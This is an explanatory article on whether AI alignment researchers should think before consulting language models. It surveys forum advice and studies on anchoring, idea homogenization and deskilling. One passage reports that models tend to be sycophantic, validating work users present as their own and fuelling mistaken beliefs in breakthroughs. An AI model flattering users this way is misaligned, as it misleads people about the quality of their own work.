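# Forming one's own view before asking a language model in AI alignment research

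## What the advice says and what it responds to

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Some people in and around the field advise researchers to form their own view before consulting a large language model (LLM). LLMs learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, code and, as agents, carry out whole tasks. Many researchers use them daily, including those who study them. The people who give this advice disagree about which tasks call for it and what it protects.

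A researcher might suspect that a model behaves better when it can detect that it is being tested, and want an experiment that would show this. If she gives a language model this half-formed idea and asks for experiments, she will have five within seconds, each with a title and a rationale. Her job then changes from designing an experiment to picking one. She can't tell from the list whether a sixth, which she might have thought of herself in half an hour, would have been better than all five.

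Suppose she first spends fifteen minutes writing down her own answer. She has to decide how to measure "behaves better", and may well find that she meant two different things by it. She also notes the experiment she would run and the result that would make her abandon the idea. When she then asks the model, it gives the same five suggestions, but now she can see that two match hers, a third relies on a definition she has already rejected, and a fourth addresses an objection she missed. She gains partly from having her own answer to compare with the model's, and partly from the writing itself. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* describes a theory that composing text turns vague intuitions into explicit statements, which lets the writer see the gaps.

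Attempting first means forming one's own answer before reading the model's. The order matters because the first answer a person sees influences the ones they come up with afterward, an effect called anchoring. Someone who reads five proposals and then tries to think of a sixth is likely to come up with a variation on one of them.

When she simply asked, she was also doing cognitive offloading, which is handing a mental task to a tool instead of doing it oneself. People did this long before chatbots, and Sarkar (2025), in *AI as Tool for Thought*, cites research from 2015 on offloading to smartphones. Offloading becomes over-reliance when someone depends on a model more than its reliability, or their own need to understand, justifies. Even if a model is right 99 times in 100 and its user has little reason to double-check, a researcher who has to defend a method, or build the next one on it,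 may still need to have worked it through.

### A pause at the moment of asking

Raymond Arnold (Raemon), a moderator of LessWrong, a forum long interested in reasoning and AI, proposed a habit for fighting what he called LLM-induced brain atrophy. It is a trigger-action plan, a rule that ties a chosen response to a noticeable event. The trigger is sending a query to an LLM, and the response is to open a document and "think on purpose". Arnold does this by asking himself first what his goals are right now and then what would be the best thing to do next, and he tries to find at least three answers to each question. After that he is happy to let his thoughts wander.

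Raemon's advice allows researchers to keep asking models. Taken literally, his plan has them start thinking after they send a query, when they would otherwise be waiting. His two questions are also broader than the query. Someone who has just asked a model to fix a bug, and then writes down three goals, might notice that the buggy experiment was not worth running. The document is meant to mark a change of activity. He thinks people who are good enough at thinking may not need one, provided they know what thinking on purpose is and can tell whether they are doing it.

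One reader replied by describing a habit closer to attempting the problem first. When they expect to be able to answer a question, they work on it before reading the model's response, or before sending the query at all, and treat the response as a second opinion. They gave two reasons, neither of which was protecting the brain. They often expect the model's answer to be disappointing, in which case they would have to solve the problem themselves anyway, so they see no reason to wait. The model may also give an answer with a subtle but deep flaw, which is easier to catch by comparing it with an independent answer. The reader makes an exception for primers on unfamiliar subjects, because they mostly trust models on the broad outlines of established knowledge and would otherwise have read the same facts on a website, with no more mental exercise.

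From this the reader concluded that, in general, people who distrust models to the right degree need no special routine, because thinking first is then common sense. That works as long as models deserve the distrust. As models improve, well-informed users expect disappointment less often and so have less reason to think first, regardless of what is happening to their own skill.

An answer further down the thread describes work where that motive no longer applies. Its writer often expects the model to get things right and the result to be easy to check, as with boilerplate code. Sometimes a project splits into separate subproblems, and little is lost by handing one to a model and working on another, even if the model may fail. During one project the writer kept three copies of the code open and spent about half the time managing three "junior dev LLM employees". Another reason for working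 this way was to find out which habits would suit the stronger models available six months later, and to pass them on.

Online Journalism Blog's *Parallel prompting* (February 2026) recommends a stricter variant for journalists, in which they do a task by hand while the model does the same task. A reporter might brainstorm story ideas while ChatGPT does the same, look for leads in a company report that Google's NotebookLM is also searching, or draft a freedom-of-information request while Claude drafts its own. The stated purpose is to avoid deskilling, which means losing, or never developing, the ability to do a task without the tool. The person saves no time on the task, which hardly matters for a ten-minute brainstorm, but few researchers would accept that for a week of programming.

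### Keeping models out of some tasks

Other people base their advice on the type of task rather than the order of work. A contributor to the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, argues that researchers should not use LLMs for brainstorming or for any core writing. The contributor is open to using them to summarise large amounts of material, search, crunch data, and edit text and correct grammar, but says that anyone who searches with a model should also rely heavily on other sources. The discussion mentions GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so at least part of it dates from then or later.

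The contributor's evidence comes from watching colleagues, including at a grant-writing day in AI safety that began from ChatGPT's list of ideas. The contributor reports that colleagues now write worse drafts unaided than they did a year earlier, and that people who once answered questions on the spot now say they will ask the chatbot. The contributor also worries that polished AI text makes weak job candidates look strong, and that research communities are sliding into gradual disempowerment, in which people cede control to AI systems bit by bit. The contributor rejects the reply that researchers only need newer models or better prompts, saying that the newest models produce the same pattern and that the people who recommend better prompting show the symptoms themselves. One person's observations cannot establish how common any of this is, but they show that the advice responds to a workplace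 where "ask Claude" has become the standard answer to a new idea.

A commenter wanted a softer conclusion, that researchers should be mindful about how they use models. The commenter pointed out that calculators have made people lazy at mental arithmetic but are still worth having, and that a model can find a flaw in an argument today that a colleague would have found some days later. The two are partly talking about different stages of work, because the contributor objects to the model supplying the ideas, while in the commenter's best examples a person already has an idea.

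*Why You Should Almost Never Use AI to Write Anything Substantive* (Grunewald, August 2026) bans something narrower, the use of AI to compose text such as blog posts, research reports, memos and even thoughtful emails. Grunewald would keep the ban even when the human supplies very detailed bullet points or dictated thoughts and edits the result. The reasons include that writing is part of thinking, that AI prose is vague and wrong in ways that are hard to notice, and that passing it off unlabelled is rude and misleading. A researcher could follow this rule and still take every idea from a model, which is what the EA Forum contributor most wants to prevent. Neither writer advises against using models altogether, and both positions are far from cyborgism, a 2023 proposal to speed up alignment research by joining people closely with language models while the human steers.

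### Whether to ask before writing an idea up

Supporters of attempting a problem first tend to overlook the risk that somebody has already had the idea. One participant in a LessWrong exchange argued that people may waste their time if they write up an idea before running a batch of LLM queries and requesting "deep research" reports, the long surveys with references that chatbot makers began to offer in December 2024. The participant added that experts have little time to read, let alone to help other people with their reading.

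Another participant disliked the suggestion because of past experience. This person used to research a topic at length before saying anything about it, and often ran out of energy and interest before writing the view down, so nobody learned whether it was new. Nobody could point out a misconception either, because nobody could see that the person had been thinking about the subject. The objection most relevant to attempting first was that research could overwrite anything subtle and interesting in the original view without the thinker noticing.

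The obvious remedy is to write the view down, research, then go back and compare. The participant mentioned this but admitted to rarely doing it. Trigger-action plans are meant for this sort of gap between knowing and doing. The advocate of querying first acknowledged a tradeoff, since early writing leaves visible evidence of thought, but called that evidence "questionably positive" when the writer had not bothered to read what others had thought.

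Searching for earlier work is also hard because two people with essentially the same idea usually describe it in different words. Another piece of advice on LessWrong is that anyone with a seemingly original idea should run at least a quick web search straight away, and a proper literature search if time allows, using a language model to find search terms. The researcher asks the model how philosophers, psychologists or economists might frame the idea and which thinkers they associate with it, then uses the answers to search the databases and forums where earlier work is likely to be.

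Much of the disagreement goes away when private notes are kept separate from public posts. Searching first could save a researcher the effort of writing a polished post, but a rough paragraph takes only ten minutes and is enough to preserve original ideas that research might overwrite. A researcher can write that paragraph, search, and only then decide whether the post is worth writing.

### The case for heavy use

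Neel Nanda, who in 2025 led a Google DeepMind team working on mechanistic interpretability (the study of how models work from their internal weights and activations), thinks using models too little is a bigger risk for newcomers than using them too much. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that anyone trying to get into a field without LLMs is making a mistake. In his written advice to beginners, last updated that September, he explains that models struggle to beat experts but often beat novices. He told Wiblin that models are not perfectly reliable, but neither are junior people, so perfect reliability is the wrong standard. For a beginner, the sensible comparison is with the other help available, and a beginner reading a hard paper late in the evening often has no other help.

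Nanda also compares two groups of his own trainees at MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research. He found the group he taught about six months before writing much better than the group six months earlier, and he attributes a good part of the difference to better models, especially for coding. This is one mentor's impression, and he may have selected or taught the later group better. He was also judging trainees who were using AI, so their ability to work without it could have risen or fallen without his noticing.

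Much of Nanda's practical advice involves attempting something before asking the model for help. His key exercise is for learning the field's core techniques, such as activation patching, in which a researcher copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. The learner gives an LLM a survey of the techniques, describes each one to it, asks for criticism, and repeats this until the description is right. Nanda thinks people are too passive with models, asking for a summary of a paper and reading it without being able to tell whether they have understood anything. He suggests they instead summarise the paper to the model in their own words, or ask it for exercises that test their comprehension.

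Nanda is stricter still about code, where he finds models most obviously useful. In tutorials, learners may use a model only as a tutor and may not copy and paste what it writes. With a new software library, they should try to write the code themselves and turn to the model when stuck. If a model wrote most of the code for a key experiment, he advises re-implementing it by hand before publication, in case it has a silly bug. Before testing a hypothesis, he wants researchers to set a five-minute timer and list the ways it could be false. He also suggests asking a model to attack the argument, but thinks this probably won't work.

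Nanda and Raemon disagree less than they seem to. Nanda cares how much help a learner gets, and Raemon cares what the person does around each request, so a student could easily follow both pieces of advice.

Nanda's advice on using models distinguished novices from experts, and he expected it to go out of date fast. Models at the end of 2026 are far stronger than those he was describing, so many more people are now in the novice's position, with a model that does parts of their job better than they do. His argument for using models is now stronger for these people. His exercises are still just as useful, because they test what the learner understands, and a better model can test that more effectively.

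### Lost variety, lost skill and unnoticed error

People who give or dispute this advice often describe three dangers as if they were a single one, and a remedy for one can fail to address the others.

Homogenization is a fall in the variety of ideas across a group, and it can happen even if each member's ideas improve. Each researcher may be making a good choice by taking the model's best suggestion, but the field can still end up with two hundred people on the same few projects. No individual would notice this from their own work. Attempting a problem first helps with this only if researchers sometimes keep their own ideas after comparing them with the model's. Someone who practises parallel prompting every day but always chooses the model's version maintains their own skill without adding to the range of ideas.

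Loss of skill affects the individual, and it can go unnoticed for as long as the tool is available. A perfectly accurate model would not remove the worry and might make it worse, since it would take away the second-opinion reader's reasons for working things out. People tend to describe the loss in stronger terms than the evidence supports. "Brain atrophy", for example, suggests an injury. The FAQ for *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper that set off many alarming headlines, contains a request, reproduced by Willison (2025), not to use words such as "brain rot", "harm" or "damage" about the paper's findings. On LessWrong, justismills sees a weak moral panic, as described in *justismills's shortform*. A commenter had decided that justismills's LLM habits were unhealthy because a post on fixing typos left out spellcheck, which justismills had thought too obvious to mention. Justismills argues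 that even if LLMs do turn out to be bad for thinking, that is a poor explanation for any particular person's mistake without good evidence.

The risk of unnoticed error depends on how reliable the model is and how well its user checks it. An independent answer helps most directly with this problem, because a disagreement with the model shows the researcher where to look. But it does not help with every kind of error. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn’t real* is about people who wrongly believe they are doing novel research with an LLM. Such a person may well have started with their own idea, which the model then agreed with. Models tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, and they often validate work that a user presents as their own. The post therefore offers a prompt that does not reveal whose project it is and tells the model to consider several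 hypotheses about the project, giving each a probability at every step. Nanda's blunter suggestion is to tell the model that some moron wrote it.

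## Whether shared models make researchers' ideas alike

The EA Forum contributor who wants models kept out of brainstorming went to the AI safety grant-writing day expecting to brainstorm. Instead, the lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT, and the participants spent the day working on each of them. Anyone who suggested something else was told that the ideas were already decided. By the end of the day, the contributor says, the document was basically identical to ChatGPT's first response. The proposal won funding, although the contributor thought the ideas were dull, six years out of date, already done by other teams, and too American for a European project.

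One anecdote can show that a list from ChatGPT sometimes replaces a brainstorm, even among academics who came to think together, and that funders don't always stop it. It can't show how common this is, or that the cancelled brainstorm would have gone better. It also doesn't separate the effect of ChatGPT, which supplied the list, from that of the lead author, who refused to reopen it. A lead author who refused to reopen a list of their own ten ideas would have ended the discussion just as effectively, but a team in another city would then probably have started from a different ten. The worry about homogenization is that if both teams ask ChatGPT, they will start from similar lists.

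The argument is that models give similar answers to similar questions and people anchor on those answers, so a field whose researchers share a few models explores fewer directions. This is most harmful in a young field, where researchers don't yet know which directions are good.

### Why correlation matters

Suppose ten researchers each estimate the chance that a safety technique will work, and someone averages their estimates. Independent errors partly cancel out in the average. But if all ten consulted the same model, their estimates share some of its errors, which averaging can't remove.

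When n estimates are equally reliable and each pair has correlation r, their average is as reliable as the average of n/(1+(n−1)r) independent estimates. At r = 0.5, ten researchers' estimates therefore count as about 1.8 independent ones. Adding researchers barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates cannot exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. At r = 0.1, ten researchers' estimates count as about 5.3. These values of r are only illustrations.

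The formula describes averaged estimates and fits the search for new ideas only loosely. A search depends on its best result, so one odd proposal that works can be worth more than all the others combined. Several people pursuing the same good idea may also finish sooner or catch each other's mistakes. The formula still applies in that ten people looking in nearly the same place search much less than ten people looking in different places.

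### How similar the models' answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the time metaphors from 25 models, they saw just two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

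In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined the work of Jiang and colleagues, partly using answers that the original team shared. They found many clusters where Jiang and colleagues had described two. Of the original answers they examined, 90% used the river as a metaphor for time and only 3% used weaving, alongside many rarer metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

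Their more important objection is that Jiang and colleagues used too low a baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. Any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, which still indicates some convergence, but much less than the first comparison suggested.

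Finding one dominant metaphor instead of two doesn't offer much comfort to someone worried about research ideas. The bigger gap is that neither team measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might do it nearly as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with human participants but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

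In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) gave people and three models the same metaphor tasks. They told the models to answer as the actual participants, using details such as age, education and first language. Every set of model answers was less varied than every set of human answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest, with about 75% of the variety of people working without AI. Raising the models' randomness increased variety until the text began to break down. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), people without AI also produced the most diverse set of product ideas, although prompting and human-guided exploration of the problem narrowed the gap.

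Metaphors and product ideas differ greatly from research plans, and researchers who each describe their own work to a model are asking it different questions. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a case closer to research planning in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*. They gave Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked it for one future direction for each. Two pairs of researchers received near-duplicate directions, all about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, which left 22 distinct directions.

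Four out of 24 is some overlap, but far from a hivemind. It is hard to call it high or low without knowing what the researchers would have chosen themselves, since people in the same subfield often have the same idea anyway. The result does suggest that a model given even a little personal context makes more varied suggestions than one would expect from the time metaphors.

Prompting a model to be original helps only a little. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for originality in several ways, such as telling the model to be a poet known for startling imagery. With the strongest wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, but that increase could have been due to chance.

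### What people do with the answers

In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the advice to attempt a problem first. They asked 60 people to list ideas supporting a health claim, such as that putting urine on a jellyfish sting can make it worse. Thirty could use GPT-4 from the start, while the other thirty had to write at least three ideas before opening it.

People who started with the model shared more wording with its suggestions, scoring 0.899 on average against 0.648 for those who started alone. Those who started alone felt more ownership (4.99 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). They also listed more ideas, 5.6 on average against 3.9, but this difference was only marginal (p = 0.063, where the usual threshold is 0.05). The variety within each person's list did not differ detectably between the groups.

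Some of the difference in similarity comes from the design, because one group had already written down three ideas before seeing anything they could copy. Arguably, this is the purpose of the advice. But it makes the experiment better evidence that people keep ideas they have written down than that they think more freely once they start using the model. Qin and colleagues also measured how far each person's ideas were from the model's, whereas homogenization is about how far people's ideas are from one another's. And they told participants not to worry about whether their ideas were factual, which alignment researchers cannot ignore.

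Having an idea first may not keep it distinct from other people's if a model then rewrites it. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to think of new uses for car sensors and refine their ideas, either alone or with one of several versions of a language model. A version that rewrote the ideas raised their quality ratings from automotive experts, but it made the ideas more alike across participants and left people feeling less ownership. Another version only asked questions, which improved quality, preserved ownership and increased diversity. A second experiment, with 640 people and product ideas, supported these results. A researcher could get much of this benefit by having the model ask questions about a draft plan instead of improving it.

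Dong and Yakura found a similar divide among people writing metaphors. When a model suggested the metaphors, the group's metaphors became more alike. When people wrote their own and the model only helped with the explanation, the metaphors stayed about as varied as those of people without AI, though the explanations became more similar in style. Refinement didn't make the ideas more alike here because the model left the metaphors unchanged. A model rewriting a whole research proposal might change the ideas too.

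In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021. The revisions moved the essays in a common direction and changed their meaning even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. In a separate trial, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and essays that took no side were nearly 70% more common among those who used a model extensively. The participants chose how much to use it, so people without a firm opinion may have used it more.

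*Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence against keeping the model away for too long. In the study, 148 three-person teams designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a backpack and a pet accessory. Each team spent 15 minutes searching for ideas, 15 minutes selecting and developing the best ones, and 10 minutes reviewing. Experts rated teams that had a model during the search 4.88 for creativity on average, and teams that had it only during selection 4.52. Teams with no model averaged 4.39, which was not significantly different from the score of teams that had it only during selection.

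Huang and colleagues attribute this to how late some ideas arrive. An idea from the search stage has to compete with all the others for a place in the final proposal. Teams that first got the model during selection used it to start searching again and had little time left to compare the new ideas with the ones they had already chosen. This needn't contradict *Timing Matters*, where both groups had the model before selection began.

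Teams that had a model during the search also drafted fewer ideas themselves, 1.3 against 3.9 for teams without one. They ended the search with about 20 ideas, against 4 for the other teams, but nearly 19 of the 20 came from the model. Huang and colleagues had no group that first brainstormed alone and then used the model while still collecting ideas. If both experiments are right, that order would suit a researcher best. She would write down her own ideas, ask the model for more, and only then choose.

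### From single ideas to a whole field

Dong and Yakura's experiment shows how the individual's interest can conflict with the group's. People who took their metaphors from the model ended up with more similar metaphors, but independent evaluators rated these people as more creative. A researcher who turns down the model's suggestion to keep the field's ideas varied could end up with a weaker grant application.

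In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Yet samples of papers that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than samples of other papers.

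Most of the AI in the data is older machine learning, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements, although people often cite this result in arguments about chatbots. Hao and colleagues left out computer science and mathematics, and they describe their results for generative AI as preliminary. They attribute the narrowing to AI methods drawing scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. This process is different from anchoring, and working out an answer before opening ChatGPT would not reduce it.

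In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues looked for a change in topic diversity after chatbots arrived. They measured how much the vocabulary of randomly paired papers overlapped, using 2.5 million full papers from 2015 to 2025. Topic diversity stayed practically flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell almost steadily, but the decline began well before 2022 and has since slowed slightly. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field converging on deep learning and generative AI.

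The decline in health and life sciences, which steepened after 2022, is weaker evidence for the worry than it first seemed. Much of it came from standard passages about licensing, disclosures and authors' contributions, which journals increasingly require. When Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 such phrases, most of the decline disappeared.

This is better evidence about LLMs than Hao and colleagues have, and it counts against any large narrowing of topics by 2025. But the measure is coarse. Two papers on detecting deception in models would look close together whether they took the same approach or opposite ones, so researchers could converge on methods without changing the measure much. The data also stop before 2026, when models took on a much larger share of research.

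Models may also influence which ideas pass peer review. An earlier analysis had found that language models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that those reviews gave scores one point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. A researcher who develops an unusual idea alone may still have it judged by reviewers who use the same model as each other.

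None of these studies measured alignment research. Hao and colleagues excluded computer science, the discipline that most alignment research belongs to. Bekkerman and colleagues included computer science but did not report alignment research separately, and the 24 researchers in Xu and colleagues' test worked on efficient AI, medical AI and video. That leaves only the EA Forum contributor's impression that well-worn proposals on transparency, accountability and fairness have crowded out original ones. A training programme could test this fairly easily by collecting applicants' project ideas before and after they consult a model and checking whether the second set is more alike.

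These experiments don't test the claim that alignment research needs a variety of ideas. The argument for variety is that nobody yet knows which approach will keep very capable systems safe, and a field that relies on one family of methods could discover too late that they share a flaw. But a small field may need several teams working on the same problem to make progress or to check one another's results. Alignment researchers' ideas had also converged before chatbots, because many researchers read the same forums, learned from the same mentors and applied to the same funders. Shared models do harm only to the extent that they add to this similarity.

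Shared models could also make researchers' ideas less alike. Xu and colleagues built a system that generates several directions for each researcher, then chooses among them so that researchers don't all receive the same one. Across 95 AI researchers, the average similarity between each suggestion and its closest match was 0.608, down from 0.663 when everyone was given their top-scoring direction. The suggestions kept 99.9% of their score for fitting the researcher, although a language model did the scoring. But someone has to run the system for the whole group, and researchers who each use a chat model separately don't get this coordination.

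## Whether reliance weakens research skill

A researcher who can no longer plan an experiment alone after relying on a model for two years has lost a skill, while a student who has used a model from the start may never have learned that skill. People call both deskilling, but The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "deskilling" only for experts who get worse and "never-skilling" for novices who never become good. Detecting lost skill requires following experts over time, while detecting never-skilling requires testing whether novices who learned with the tool do worse than novices who learned without it.

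A model can also worsen a person's work without weakening their skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy. Those physicians may have diagnosed as well as before once they stopped using the model. Someone can also produce excellent work with a model and learn nothing from it. The best measure of skill is therefore how well a person performs once the tool is taken away.

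People who expect reliance to weaken skill usually argue that the effort of producing an answer builds the ability to produce the next one. A programmer who spends twenty minutes finding out why her code crashes will probably recognise the same fault next time. If a model fixes it, she gets working code without the practice. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a study of people playing the board game Othello with an AI assistant, describes an extreme case. One player typed "[W]here?!" to ask for a move and then just "now?" four times, none of which required the player to understand the board.

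### Trials that found harm

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people learn less when they work with AI. They recruited 52 software engineers, most of them junior, who used Python regularly but didn't know Trio, a Python library for programs that run several tasks at once. The engineers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50%, against 67% for those who coded by hand. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could easily have been due to chance.

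The gap was widest on debugging questions. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin work, suggests in its summary of the trial that people who coded by hand ran into more errors and so got more practice at fixing them. The quiz came straight after the task, so it can't show whether the gap would have closed after a few weeks of using Trio at work.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments with a total of 1,222 online participants. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants who had started with the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%.

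Part of that gap came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but not from the AI group, where the assistant could solve the problems for them. In the second experiment they screened everyone with a short test beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, while the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, again found a larger gap, 76% against 89%.

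The chatbot group probably did worse on fractions once the chatbot was removed because they had missed the warm-up that the other group got, or resented losing their helper. Ten minutes with a chatbot can't have made adults forget fractions. Their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so an annoyed participant had little reason to keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing problems solved in seconds makes unaided work feel slower and harder, so people are more inclined to hand over the next problem as well. If so, the effect could build up over months of daily use. But they tested people immediately, and nobody knows whether the effect lasted even a few hours.

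In the second experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for solutions. They solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand.

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the results don't establish that asking for hints is safe. Someone in a hurry might both ask for answers and rush the final problems. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89% of the final problems, while the group without AI solved only 77%. Both groups had done the same fractions practice without AI help, so the people who ignored the assistant were probably more able or more motivated to begin with.

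### A trial that found a benefit

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as CRISPR gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half, chosen at random, could use AI. On an unaided test straight afterwards, these students scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068).

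Some of the immediate gain may reflect cheating. More students in the AI group broke the rules of the first test, and leaving out those who admitted it cuts the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later.

The benefit is in line with other research. Contractor and Reyes averaged the results of 14 other experiments in which students learned with AI and then took a test without it, and found a gain of 0.19 standard deviations. But many experiments in this field use specially designed tutoring systems, so the average may overstate the benefit of an ordinary chatbot.

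Contractor and Reyes think the effect depends on how students use the model. They read the chat logs and found that 61% of about 70 AI users only worked with the model, mainly by asking it to explain concepts. Another 9%, or just six people, only had it do the work for them, and most of the rest did both. Those six handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than those of the group without AI, but the advantage was gone when they wrote without AI a week later.

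Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern among their engineers. Seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, and four who delegated all the coding averaged 39%. Two other results fit less well with the advice to attempt a problem first. The best average, 86%, came from two people who had the model generate the code and then asked it questions until they understood. The worst, 24%, came from four who relied on the model to debug or check their code. These groups are tiny, but it makes sense that people would learn little from writing a first draft if a model then fixed every problem in it.

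Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assigned people to be steered towards a particular way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. In four, steering people away from simply taking answers raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In one of the others, written guidance persuaded students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. So how people use the tool has its own effect on test scores, though changing it doesn't always help.

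It probably doesn't explain the whole conflict. Contractor and Reyes tested facts and concepts, which a model can explain well, whereas people learn fractions and debugging mostly by doing them. The students in their lab also had little else to do, and those with AI spent as long on the topic as those without it. A researcher with a deadline would probably use the model to finish sooner.

### Working alone before asking for help

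Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, came closest to measuring the value of attempting a problem before asking for help. They asked 124 people to put six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle part of the session, some of them could give up points for help from a simulated assistant that was always right. Each request revealed the position of one object.

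By the final part, when nobody had help, people who had never had access to it had sped up by 1.95 correct objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for those whose help had been expensive and 1.32 for those whose help had been cheap. This is weak evidence, because the difference between cheap help and none is significant only by a lenient test (one-sided, p < 0.10). The groups were equally accurate at the end, so any harm was to speed.

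Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time on each puzzle that people spent working alone before their first request. Those who spent a larger share alone improved more. After accounting for this share and for initial ability, Wu and colleagues found no detectable relation between the number of requests and improvement. These results are consistent with a benefit from attempting first, but the study did not assign people to work alone for longer, so keen participants may have both held out longer and learned faster.

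Assisted work was also a misleading guide to skill. When Wu and colleagues predicted people's final speed from their speed in the middle part, they overestimated those who had asked for help and underestimated those who hadn't. Nanda's impression that his trainees have improved has the same problem. People's own impressions of how much AI helps them may be no more reliable. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, students not allowed to use AI guessed it would have raised their score a week later by 25.5 points, more than six times the real effect.

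### Experts who already have the skill

The main field evidence on experts comes from colonoscopy. A Polish study that Sánchez reviews covered 19 endoscopists who had started using software that highlights possible growths on the screen. Before the software arrived, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 colonoscopies, or 28.4%. After it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 colonoscopies done without it, or 22.4%.

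If the software caused that drop, it is a serious loss of skill. But the study only compared results before and after, so a change in the patients or the workload could also explain the drop. Sánchez treats the result as a reason for further research and says it doesn't establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A Norwegian trial didn't find the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. The experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the period and 27.2% after it. The margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, so a smaller loss than the Polish one is still possible. Inexperienced endoscopists improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while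 using the software, but Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement after it was removed, once they adjusted for differences between patients.

Spotting a polyp on a moving image is very different from reading a proof or a paper. Contractor and Reyes mention a 2026 experiment on work closer to research, in which using an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize and adopt what was good in a draft. If so, heavy use may be less risky for experts than for novices, at least in work that consists of reading and writing.

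### Whether writing is thinking

People who object to AI writing mostly argue from experience. Justis Mills, an editor who posts on LessWrong, argued in March 2026 that someone who writes about a subject they don't understand will produce a mess until they sort out the idea. A model removes this check by turning a vague idea into clear prose. Mills had recently asked Claude to revise a paper's abstract, and the result looked good. Mills rewrote it from scratch anyway, and only then noticed that Claude had included unnecessary details and stressed unimportant points.

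Grunewald makes the same argument about whole reports. Somebody has to hold all the evidence and arguments in their head, and writing forces the author to do it. He quotes the editor Clara Collier, who sometimes struggles to write a transition and then realises the two points don't belong together. A model given the same outline, Collier says, "is not going to stop and consider maybe the outline is bad".

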